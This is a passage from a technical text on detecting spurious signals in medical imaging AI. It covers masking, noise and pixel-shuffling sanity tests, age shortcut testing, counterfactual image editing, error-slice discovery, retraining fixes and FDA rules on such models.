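In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) borrowed the *sanity test* from software engineering, where it means a quick check for obviously false results before more demanding testing. Their example was a network that detects pancreatic cancer in CT scans.

They built it on data with the same weakness as the COVID-19 detectors' data. The 82 scans of healthy pancreases came from one public collection, made on Philips and Siemens scanners, and the 82 scans with tumours came from another, made on General Electric scanners.

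The team prepared four versions of each scan and trained a separate network on each:

| What the scans showed | AUROC on held-out scans of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Only the pancreas and any tumour | 0.82 |
| The whole scan | 0.95 |
| The whole scan with the pancreas and any tumour removed | 0.97 |
| Only image noise | 0.98 |

The researchers made the noise images by subtracting each slice of a scan from the next, which cancels most of the anatomy. They then kept only small, uniform patches with no visible edges and averaged them. The result looks like grey static, but it separated the cancer patients from the healthy ones better than the pancreas did.

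A reliable detector should score about 0.5 both on scans without the pancreas and on noise, and its performance should not change with how much of the surroundings is visible. This detector failed all three tests. The network trained on whole scans also did about as well on scans without a pancreas, which is direct evidence that it didn't need the organ.

Each held-out set had only 17 scans, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 0.98 and chance is too large to be sampling error. All the networks did significantly worse on scans of 116 other patients. The sanity tests, which used only the original data, had already indicated that this might happen.

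The researchers did not show which difference between the collections was responsible. They list several candidates, including the scanners, the image reconstruction software and the way the contrast dye had spread through the pancreas. They could not separate these because the public files lacked many of the scan settings.

### Signals inside the organ and disease outside it

A masking test can find a spurious signal only if the signal remains in the image after the organ is masked. A mask that covers the lungs also covers most of a chest drain, so a pneumothorax detector that relied on drains could fail on the masked images, which would make it appear sound.

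Sourget and colleagues found a possible example in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the proportions of the *optic disc*, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The team trained networks on some of 1,345 photographs and tested them on the rest. The networks had an AUROC of 0.68 on full images, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with a rectangle covering it. A developer would probably accept these results as a pass.

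The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc in one group of patients but not the other. For the network trained on discs alone, the AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The researchers conclude that disc size affects the network's predictions, which could harm patients from populations with larger or smaller discs. However, the larger opening also exposes a ring of retina around the disc, so size wasn't the only thing that changed. The experiment also didn't test the network trained on full photographs. The result gives reason to suspect that the network relies on disc size, but confirming this would require images that differ only in disc size.

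If a disease affects tissue outside the mask, masking can also wrongly suggest that a network relies on a spurious signal. Mahmood and colleagues removed the whole pancreas instead of only the tumour because a tumour often distorts the anatomy around it. Some of that distortion may extend beyond the pancreas, so a network that uses only real signs of disease could still score above 0.5. The noise images are less prone to this error because they contain almost no anatomy.

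The tester therefore needs to know everywhere the disease can appear, but the signs of some diseases have no clear boundary. For example, it would be hard to say which part of a patient's record to delete to remove the evidence of sepsis.

### Shuffling the data to predict external performance

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, removed the evidence of disease without locating it. They randomly rearranged all the pixels in each X-ray, which destroys every shape but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. They also shuffled CT scans, heart traces (ECGs), lung sounds, and the words and letters of hospital discharge summaries, and a doctor can't read any of the shuffled versions.

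The researchers assumed that a diagnosis depends mainly on structure, such as the shape of the heart on an X-ray, and that the mixture of bright and dark pixels mostly reflects the scanner and its settings. They trained a new network on the shuffled data, with a fresh rearrangement in each pass so that it couldn't learn to undo one. Anything it scored above 0.5 counted as a shortcut. They then subtracted this from the ordinary internal score:

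estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

The team tested the formula on data from 207,487 patients in 13 datasets. These are some of the results, which can differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding:

| Training data | Internal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimated external AUROC | Measured external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from Boston, tested on Stanford's | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
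| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, to predict readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the internal score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in these averages, and the estimate's average absolute error was slightly larger, at about 0.05. Guessing 0.68 for every dataset would have given an average absolute error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.68. Without the ECGs, the method's error falls to about 0.03 while the constant guess is still off by 0.06, so the estimates do help predict which models will fail.

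The ECG result shows how the main assumption can fail. One of the two conditions tested was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltages in the trace. Shuffling changes the order of the voltages but not their sizes, so the network given shuffled traces could probably still use a real sign of disease. The formula would then have subtracted that sign as if it were a shortcut.

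The assumption held up well for most of the other datasets. When the team tested the shuffled networks on shuffled data from the other hospitals, the average AUROC was only 0.52, so most of what the networks had learned was specific to the original source.

The formula also assumes that the model under test gains as much from brightness as a network can, which is harder to defend. The shuffled score comes from a separate network that could learn only from brightness, and the model under test may have ignored brightness. If that model used only the anatomy and scored 0.99, while a shuffled network scored 0.80, the formula would still predict 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues accept that a network may rely on the real signal instead when it is easy to detect, and give the example of finding a metal hip on a scan.

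The method can also be too optimistic because it misses signals that change only the arrangement of pixels, such as the position of the shoulders in the COVID-19 films. The researchers therefore say the estimate is not a lower limit on external performance. An engineer can run the test without suspecting any signal, but a shuffled score of 0.5 rules out only signals that survive shuffling.

### Shortcut testing for a patient's age

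An engineer who suspects a particular signal can vary it and see whether the model's errors change, which is called *shortcut testing*. *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, lists shortcut testing as one of three main ways to identify shortcuts, along with heat maps and edited images.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) develops a four-step test for whether a model uses patient attributes, such as age, as shortcuts. Its main example is effusion in the NIH chest X-rays.

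1. Measure how strongly the network *encodes* age, meaning how well its internal activity predicts the patient's age. The team froze the trained disease network and fitted a simple age predictor to its last internal layer. The average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The disease network had therefore picked up some information about age without any training to do so.

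2. Train many versions of the network that encode age more or less strongly. Each has a second output that predicts age from the same internal layers as the disease output. Training changes these shared layers in the direction that lowers

   disease loss + λ × age loss.

A positive λ trains the shared layers to represent age more clearly, while a negative λ trains them to make age harder to predict. The team trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 values of λ.

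3. Measure how unfair each version is. The team estimated how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age, separately for patients with and without the disease. The unfairness score *s* is the average size of these two trends. Ten years of age change the odds of a positive prediction by a factor of about e¹⁰ˢ, so a score of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade.

4. Check whether unfairness rises with the encoding of age. The team used a rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness score. A negative value means that versions with more information about age tend to be less fair.

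To check that the test works, the researchers ran it on three versions of the training data. In the original, patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. The researchers removed some patients to widen this gap to 11.2 years in the second version and to approximately match the ages in the third. The correlations were −0.22 for the original data, −0.67 with the wider gap, and 0.12 with matched ages, the last not significantly different from zero. The test thus detected the strengthened shortcut and found none in the matched data.

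### Why encoding is not reliance

Many researchers look for shortcuts by testing whether a network encodes an attribute. *ShortKit-ML* notes that sensitive attributes can often be recovered from a network's internal representation. But the network may not use that information to predict disease.

Suppose a network's last layer has two numbers, a measure of fluid around the lungs and the patient's age. If the disease score is 2 × fluid + 0 × age, anyone can read the age perfectly from the layer, but changing that number doesn't affect the diagnosis.

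Brown and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They compared two groups of networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so measuring encoding alone could not have distinguished the groups. Networks trained on the age-matched data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016, or a 1.6% change per decade. Those trained on the data with the wide age gap scored 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

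### Why age needs care

Unlike a hospital tag, age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that uses age may be more accurate. But the model may also rely on age too much, raising false alarms in older patients and missing disease in younger ones.

Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable. Their measure of unfairness compares error rates among patients with the same true diagnosis. A measure that required equal numbers of positive results at every age would penalise a model for correctly finding more disease in older people.

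In the original effusion data, making age harder to predict improved fairness slightly but lowered the AUROC. When the team tested a detector of enlarged hearts for reliance on race, encoding correlated clearly with unfairness, at 0.47. The sign is positive here because the team measured encoding by how accurately the network predicted race. Some of the fairer versions were as accurate as the original, so a developer would not have to give up accuracy for fairness.

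A model can also be unfair for reasons other than a shortcut. One skin-disease classifier was trained on data in which patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. It encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, yet the correlation between encoding and unfairness was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that acne may look different in older people or that there were too few examples. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, though, because the correlation in the original effusion data was only slightly stronger (−0.22, p = 0.02) and counted as a positive result.

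Like a matched test set, shortcut testing works only on recorded attributes. It also requires the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. It shows whether a training method tends to produce the shortcut, so a hospital with only a finished model can't use it.

### Comparing where models look

Shortcut testing doesn't show which part of the image carries the signal. The OSCAR method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* is meant to locate the signal by comparing attribution maps from three models: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, and a reference trained to detect the disease on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated.

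OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It takes the median rank of each region over all the test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the tested model relies on the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex. But all three models may concentrate on the middle of the chest, so some resemblance means little. OSCAR therefore uses a *partial correlation*, which removes what the reference explains:

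(r_TA − r_TR × r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²)).

r_TA is the correlation between the tested model and the attribute model, and r_TR and r_AR are their respective correlations with the reference. If r_TA is 0.60, r_TR is 0.80 and r_AR is 0.75, the result is zero because the reference accounts for all of the correlation between the tested model and the attribute model.

In one experiment, nearly all the training X-rays with effusion came from women and nearly all those without it came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added X-rays that broke the link between sex and effusion. But in one of the two networks, sex remained almost as easy to predict from the internal activity, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the biased training data and 0.91 for balanced data. This supports Brown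 and colleagues' point about encoding.

A developer who has recorded each patient's sex could discover the same shortcut more simply by comparing error rates in the four combinations of sex and disease. OSCAR can also locate the signal, even one that people can't see. It had limited success in the chest X-rays because the regions that contributed were spread over the whole film. When the researchers reduced the influence of those regions, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

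The method also assumes that the body is in roughly the same position in every image and that the attribution maps are informative. Two models can highlight the same region for different reasons, so a high correlation does not prove reliance.

### Detectives for contrast and sharpness

An engineer may suspect that an unrecorded property of the whole image, such as contrast or sharpness, is a spurious signal. These properties depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built networks called *shortcut detectives* to look for differences in such properties across a dataset before anyone trains a disease model on it.

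One study randomly divided 46,894 chest X-rays without disease in half and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the contrast, because none of the images showed disease. The study trained a second network in the same way to detect changes in sharpness.

The team then tested each detective twice on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative films came from the same hospitals and months. The first test used the original films. If a detective could separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, that would suggest it had confused the disease with contrast or sharpness. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. For the second test, the team altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

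The team then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, a public dataset from the group behind COVID-Net, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative films with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUROC of 0.81. In three collections curated by medical professionals, the detectives' AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A disease model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 internally and 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford films had an AUROC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

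The tests therefore provided a useful warning about COVIDx, but they were run only on the data, so they can't show that the disease model relied on contrast or sharpness. The COVIDx X-rays may also have differed in many other ways. The tests also require a collection free of the suspected signal. Zhang and colleagues believed that the Henry Ford X-rays met this condition because of how the hospital had collected them and how well models trained on them worked elsewhere.

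A detective can be built for any signal that an engineer can add to an image, but she has to think of it first. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it examines | What the tester must know | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the organ | The finished model, or the data if a new model is trained | Everywhere the disease can show | Misses signals inside the mask; mistakes disease outside it for a shortcut |
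| Noise images | The data, through a new model | How to remove all the anatomy | Misses tags, body position and other visible signals |
| Shuffling | The data, through a new model | That the disease shows mainly in structure | Misses signals that depend on arrangement; mistakes changes in overall brightness or voltage caused by disease for a shortcut |
| Shortcut testing | The way of training | The attribute, recorded for each patient | Misses every other attribute; can be unreliable with small groups |
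| OSCAR | The finished model, compared with two others | The attribute, recorded for each patient, and how to balance the data | Misses every other attribute; depends on aligned images and informative maps |
| Shortcut detectives | The data | The signal, how to add it, and a collection without it | Misses every other signal; doesn't show that a disease model uses the one it finds |

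## Image editing and error analysis as searches for unsuspected signals

A masking test can show that something outside the diseased organ predicts the label, but not what it is. To find candidates, an engineer can have a program edit images until the model changes its prediction, then ask clinicians what looks different. She can also have an algorithm sort the model's errors into groups, then look for what the images in each group share. Neither method requires her to name a signal first.

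### How an editing program learns to change a prediction

A *counterfactual image* is a copy of an image, altered to see whether the model's prediction changes. A tester can make a simple one by pasting a coloured patch beside a mole, but has to choose the patch. A *generative model*, a network that produces images, can make alterations that the tester did not specify.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Their generator receives an image and a target for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The classifier stays fixed while training adjusts the generator to lower

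realism loss + prediction loss + 3 × reconstruction loss.

The prediction loss is high when the classifier's output for the edited image is far from the target. As in the COVID-19 study's CycleGAN, the realism loss keeps the edited images lifelike and the reconstruction loss discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 100, which the team lowered until people could see the changes.

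The audit then has four steps:

1. The generator makes a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image.
2. The team discards pairs that the classifier doesn't place on opposite sides of its threshold, and pairs with visible flaws.
3. Dermatologists who don't know which version is which describe the differences.
4. The team counts how often each difference appears and which version has more of it.

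The generator produces both images in a pair, so a flaw it adds to every image will not look like a difference between benign and malignant.

### What the dermatologists found

Two of the five classifiers came from consumer smartphone apps. The team trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image collection. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images and the other had 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card.

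The edited pairs for 192 images passed the screening for all five classifiers. Two dermatologists first described the differences in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a list of terms for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add to it. Reviewing twenty pairs took about half an hour, so one classifier's 192 pairs would take each dermatologist about five hours.

The most common difference was a darker lesion, a sign that dermatologists also consider when they look for melanoma. But the classifiers responded to features of the surrounding skin too, including hair, grooves, brown spots and pinkness. Some of these features pushed one classifier towards "malignant" and another towards "benign".

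The team tested pinkness directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. The DeepDerm classifier gave pinker images lower cancer scores and the Scanoma app gave them higher ones, as the edited pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The audit had identified pinkness without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, and the colour shift confirmed that it affected the scores. The team could not test most of the other features this way, because no reliable method existed for changing only one of them.

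The audit shows what may influence a classifier, but clinicians still have to decide whether the influence is spurious. Brown spots, for example, can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues considered reliance on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable. They were less sure about darker surrounding skin, which pushed predictions towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs. The darkening could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings, and the generator may change these together.

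### How the editor can hide or add a signal

The editor is also trained on images, and this training can introduce false findings into the audit. Suppose rulers appear mostly beside cancers but don't affect the classifier's predictions. If the realism loss compares edited "malignant" images only with real images that the classifier labels malignant, the editor can lower this loss by adding rulers. A dermatologist would then wrongly report rulers as a difference that might affect the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues found this fault in the earlier version of the method and fixed it by comparing edited images with real images of every kind.

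An editor can also miss a signal. If only a few of its training images contain a coloured patch, it may never learn to draw one. An editor that blurs fine detail can't show that a classifier relies on hair, which is partly why the team had to change the generator's design. An editor may make a visible and an invisible change at once, and reviewers will probably attribute the change in the classifier's output to the visible one.

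An image editor may produce realistic images without reproducing every signal a classifier might use. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish edited retinal images from real ones, but this shows only that the images look realistic.

### Adding one disease to see whether other scores rise

*RoentMod* adds a finding that the user types, such as "right upper lobe mass", to a real chest X-ray. It partly covers the X-ray with random noise, then removes the noise, guided by the text. It uses a generator trained on X-rays from one Boston hospital.

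Two readers assessed 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. The requested finding was present in 89–99% of cases for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have inflated the realism figure.

The researchers then added one of the six conditions at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the edited images. Scores for the other diseases rose too, although a model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise only the score for the added disease and any that accompany it. In one model, ElixrB, the median scores for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when the researchers added a different condition. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised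 its other scores by 20 to 58 points.

The editor may explain part of this. Readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays to which RoentMod had added oedema, and in 35–50% of those to which it had added other conditions. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may therefore be right, so the researchers also compared the models' predictions with what the readers saw. Traces of the editing could also have caused some of the change in predictions, because the test compared real X-rays with edited ones. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two edited versions.

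This test covers all 30 combinations of an added disease and another disease's score, so nobody has to suspect a particular pair. But it can't detect reliance on a hospital tag unless someone uses the editor to add one.

The researchers also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. In what they call internal validation, its AUROC was 3–19% higher than that of a model trained only on real X-rays. This validation included X-rays from the Boston hospital whose images had trained the generator. In external tests, its AUROC was 1–11% higher for five of the six conditions. The new model relied much less on unrelated diseases, but it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, probably because the researchers had added only one disease to each synthetic X-ray.

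### How an algorithm groups errors

A radiologist looked through a pneumothorax detector's errors and found that it missed pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains. *Slice discovery* algorithms automate this search by looking for *slices*, or groups of similar cases, in which the model often fails.

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with an *embedding* of each image, a list of numbers that another network produces so that similar images get similar lists. It then assumes that the images come from several overlapping groups. Each group has a typical embedding, a share of diseased cases and a share of cases that the model calls diseased. The algorithm adjusts the groups to maximise

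Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(uᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ,

where uᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, yᵢ is its true label, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and P(j) is the size of group *j* as a share of all images. The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose the model misses a collapsed lung, and the image could belong to either of two equally large groups. In each group, 90% of cases have a collapsed lung. The model calls 90% of group A healthy and 10% of group B. The image's appearance is twice as typical of B as of A. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and the image has a 33% probability of belonging to A. If γ is 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for B, so the probability rises to 82%. A high γ groups errors together even if the images look different, while a low γ groups similar-looking images but may include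 many correct predictions.

### A test on chest X-rays

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and scan details as well as images. They trained classifiers with three planted faults. For the first, they selected the training data so that tubes and other devices usually appeared on X-rays without a pneumothorax. For the second, they included very few side views of enlarged hearts, and for the third, they mislabelled some frontal X-rays.

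Each test set had 300 X-rays, 20% of them from the group on which the classifier did badly. The table shows what share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a slice belonged to that group. The last row shows the group's share of all the classifier's errors, without sorting them into slices.

| Information used for grouping | Device signal | Few side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
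| Images and scan details | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Scan details | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

For the device signal, grouping by image raised the share only from 0.47 to 0.57. Even 0.57 may overstate the method's performance, because the researchers reported the best of up to five slices, and an engineer wouldn't know which slice was best. The 0.91 for side views is less impressive because the scan details record the view.

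The method also suggests a name for what each slice has in common. It scores each word by how distinctive it is in the reports of misclassified patients, minus how distinctive it is in the reports of correctly classified patients with the same label. For the device signal, this consistently produced words such as "tube" and "line". These would have given an engineer a good candidate for the spurious signal, but a radiologist's report is unlikely to mention other signals, such as a hospital tag or scanner noise.

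Some suggestions also need interpretation. For the wrongly labelled frontal X-rays, the most distinctive word was "portable". Liu and colleagues recognised this as a clue to the frontal view, but someone else might have attributed the errors to the portable scanner.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) does not need reports because it groups errors by named concepts that the classifier predicts on the way to its answer. The names come only from concepts the classifier's developers included, so the method cannot name a signal they never thought of.

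### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a group

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 people groups of everyday photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. The participants saw 40 slices from Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, as well as random selections of errors. They wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model underperformed. The researchers then checked each hypothesis by measuring the model's accuracy on up to 40 photographs that matched it.

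Participants' hypotheses were more likely to be correct with either algorithm than with randomly selected errors. But hypotheses that fit more of the images in a slice were not significantly more likely to be correct, and participants often described the same slice differently.

A group of similar errors can mislead because it leaves out similar cases that the model got right. Suppose an error-analysis algorithm groups together 20 missed pneumothoraces, all in patients with pacemakers. If the test set contains 200 pneumothorax patients with pacemakers and the model found the other 180, its miss rate for these patients is 10%. If the model also misses 10% of the pneumothorax patients without pacemakers, the group is not evidence that pacemakers contribute to the errors. An engineer therefore needs to compare the two miss rates before she concludes that they do.

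A real difference in error rates between groups of images doesn't show why the model fails. In a case study on Stanford's chest X-rays, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that the sampled errors on ill patients were all frontal views and those on healthy patients were all side views. The model may have used the view as a shortcut, or one view may make disease harder to judge. A simple image edit can't settle which, because it can't turn a frontal X-ray into a side view.

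### When there are no errors to group

In the opening example, the model that reads the tag makes errors on two groups of X-rays, diseased ones without a tag and healthy ones with a tag. If every diseased X-ray had a tag and no healthy one did, the model would make no errors, so an algorithm that groups errors would find nothing even though the model relied entirely on the tag.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, created this situation with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients. Networks had to recognise image slices that contained a tumour. The researchers chose the training and validation images so that a second feature matched the label perfectly. For example, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength and every image without a tumour came from a scanner with another. The test images had no such link. These are the accuracies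 of a standard network, ResNet-50:

| Feature linked to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Image turned upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Every feature was perfectly correlated with the label, but only the last two dominated the model's predictions, probably because a network can detect them much more easily than the others. With these two, the validation set contained almost no errors to group.

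Image editing doesn't depend on the model making errors, so in principle it could still expose the signal. But Won and colleagues note that people cannot distinguish the two field strengths by looking at the images, so even if the editing altered the right property, a radiologist could not name it.

Researchers can use the dataset to score detection methods. They can train a model on one of the biased sets, confirm on the test images that it has learned the signal, and then ask someone who doesn't know the signal to find it. Repeating the search on models trained on the unbiased sets can reveal false alarms. A good score would be limited evidence that a method works, however, because the data come from one hospital and the two strong signals are perfectly correlated with the label, so models rely on them more completely than usual.

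### Searching the model's internal activity

Some signals are hard for a person to name, so *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for them as directions in a model's internal activity. It collects images from different classes that the model puts in the same class. If the model classifies both a diseased and a healthy patient as diseased, something the two images share may have caused the error.

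Let *v* be the list of numbers that the model's last internal layer produces for an image. The method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *A*, and keeps only the part of *v* that lies along them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

It chooses *A* so that *s* stays close to *v* and, on its own, still leads to the model's original prediction. It then retrains the model's final layer to classify the full *v* correctly but *s* badly.

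The researchers tested this on Stanford chest X-rays labelled by whether they showed a finding, with race and sex as the spurious attributes. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Two other correction methods did almost as well in the worst-performing group, reaching about 72%.

These results don't establish that the directions represent the shortcut, because Zheng and colleagues found that the correction also helped with random directions. The images may also share a real sign of disease, such as a cloudy area that has a harmless cause in the healthy patient. A direction has no name, so a clinician can't judge whether the model should use it.

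The method also depends on the model making errors. On a set of bird photographs, searching the training images gave little improvement because the model already classified most of them correctly. The researchers therefore recommend searching images that the model has not seen, but these help only if some of them lack the usual pairing of signal and label.

### Correcting a model after finding a signal

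Once a team has confirmed that a model relies on a signal, it can remove the signal from the images, collect cases that break the link, or retrain the model to ignore it. Müller and Berens compared several ways of retraining on chest X-rays in which a patient's sex matched the label for fluid around the lungs in 95% of cases, then tested the models on data with the link reversed. The uncorrected model's AUROC was 0.46, and rebalancing raised it to 0.84. Training the network to hide the patient's sex from a second classifier reached only 0.64. Another method splits the network's internal activity into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. With a measure called distance correlation, this method reached 0.49 alone and 0.85 with rebalancing, so it added almost nothing to rebalancing on these X-rays. It helped more on retinal scans with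 artificial noise, where the AUROC was 0.90 with rebalancing alone and 0.98 with both. All these methods need the value of the signal for every training image, so a team must first label any unrecorded signal throughout the data. It must also search the retrained model again before release.

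## What regulators require before a medical model is released

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to show that a medical model does not rely on a spurious signal. Regulators instead require or recommend measures that may expose this reliance, such as testing at new hospitals and reporting results for subgroups. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on spurious signals. The melanoma classifier that responded to surgical ink already had market approval when researchers discovered the problem.

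### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews software that diagnoses disease from images before a company can sell it. Its fullest advice on spurious signals is in its draft guidance for developers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency warns that a model can learn features specific to one scanner or clinical site. One of its examples is a set of photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. The agency adds that the spurious correlation may be particularly hard to identify if the validation data contain the same confounder.

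The agency's main remedy is independent test data. In general, these "should come from sites different from those used to develop" the software, and the model's developers should have no access to them. The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing at new sites would probably have exposed the misleading score of the pneumonia model trained at two hospitals, but it might not expose reliance on chest drains, because doctors use them at every hospital.

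The FDA also wants results for subgroups defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors". The last category could cover chest drains, but a developer who had never thought of them would have no reason to include them.

The test needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Suppose a developer tests a pneumothorax detector on 20 untreated patients with collapsed lungs, and it detects 17 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 64% to 95%, so the detector could miss anywhere from about 5% to more than a third of such patients.

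The agency also recommends that developers name the data used to train any pre-trained model they build on, which could help a reviewer trace an inherited shortcut. Developers should also describe any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, because retraining can change what a model relies on. The agency warns that explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" if poorly designed, and asks developers to test them.

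The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and developers may use another approach that satisfies the law. These recommendations still have some practical force, because reviewers can request more information before they decide on an application.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. FDA had put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September, and it publishes B-list documents "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for the following year.

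### Binding American rules

Federal law requires manufacturers of many devices to validate their designs. The regulation the FDA quotes in its draft requires testing "under actual or simulated use conditions". The agency planned to replace most of that regulation in February 2026 with ISO 13485, an international standard it considers substantially similar. Testing under realistic conditions may lead a developer to find a shortcut, but this requirement doesn't include looking for one.

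The FDA also sets more specific requirements, called *special controls*, for individual types of device. The regulation for software that flags urgent radiology images, 21 CFR 892.2080, comes closest to a rule on spurious signals. It requires the test data to include enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. Its examples include groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and by how the image was taken.

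A chest drain fits that description, so the FDA could insist on separate results for pneumothorax patients without one. This is stronger than the draft guidance, but it still doesn't cover unknown signals.

The agency continues to add such controls. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final orders, one for software that predicts how tissue responds to ablation (the deliberate destruction of tissue) and one for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The controls for the camera software address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

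### Decision-support software outside FDA review

Some software that advises clinicians does not need FDA review, because Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria. The first, as summarised in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it must not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. Software that reads X-rays, CT scans or dermoscopic images therefore remains a device.

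The other three criteria require the software to work with medical information, support a health professional rather than a patient, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A model that uses only health records, like the sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals adopted, may pass the first criterion but must also meet the other three.

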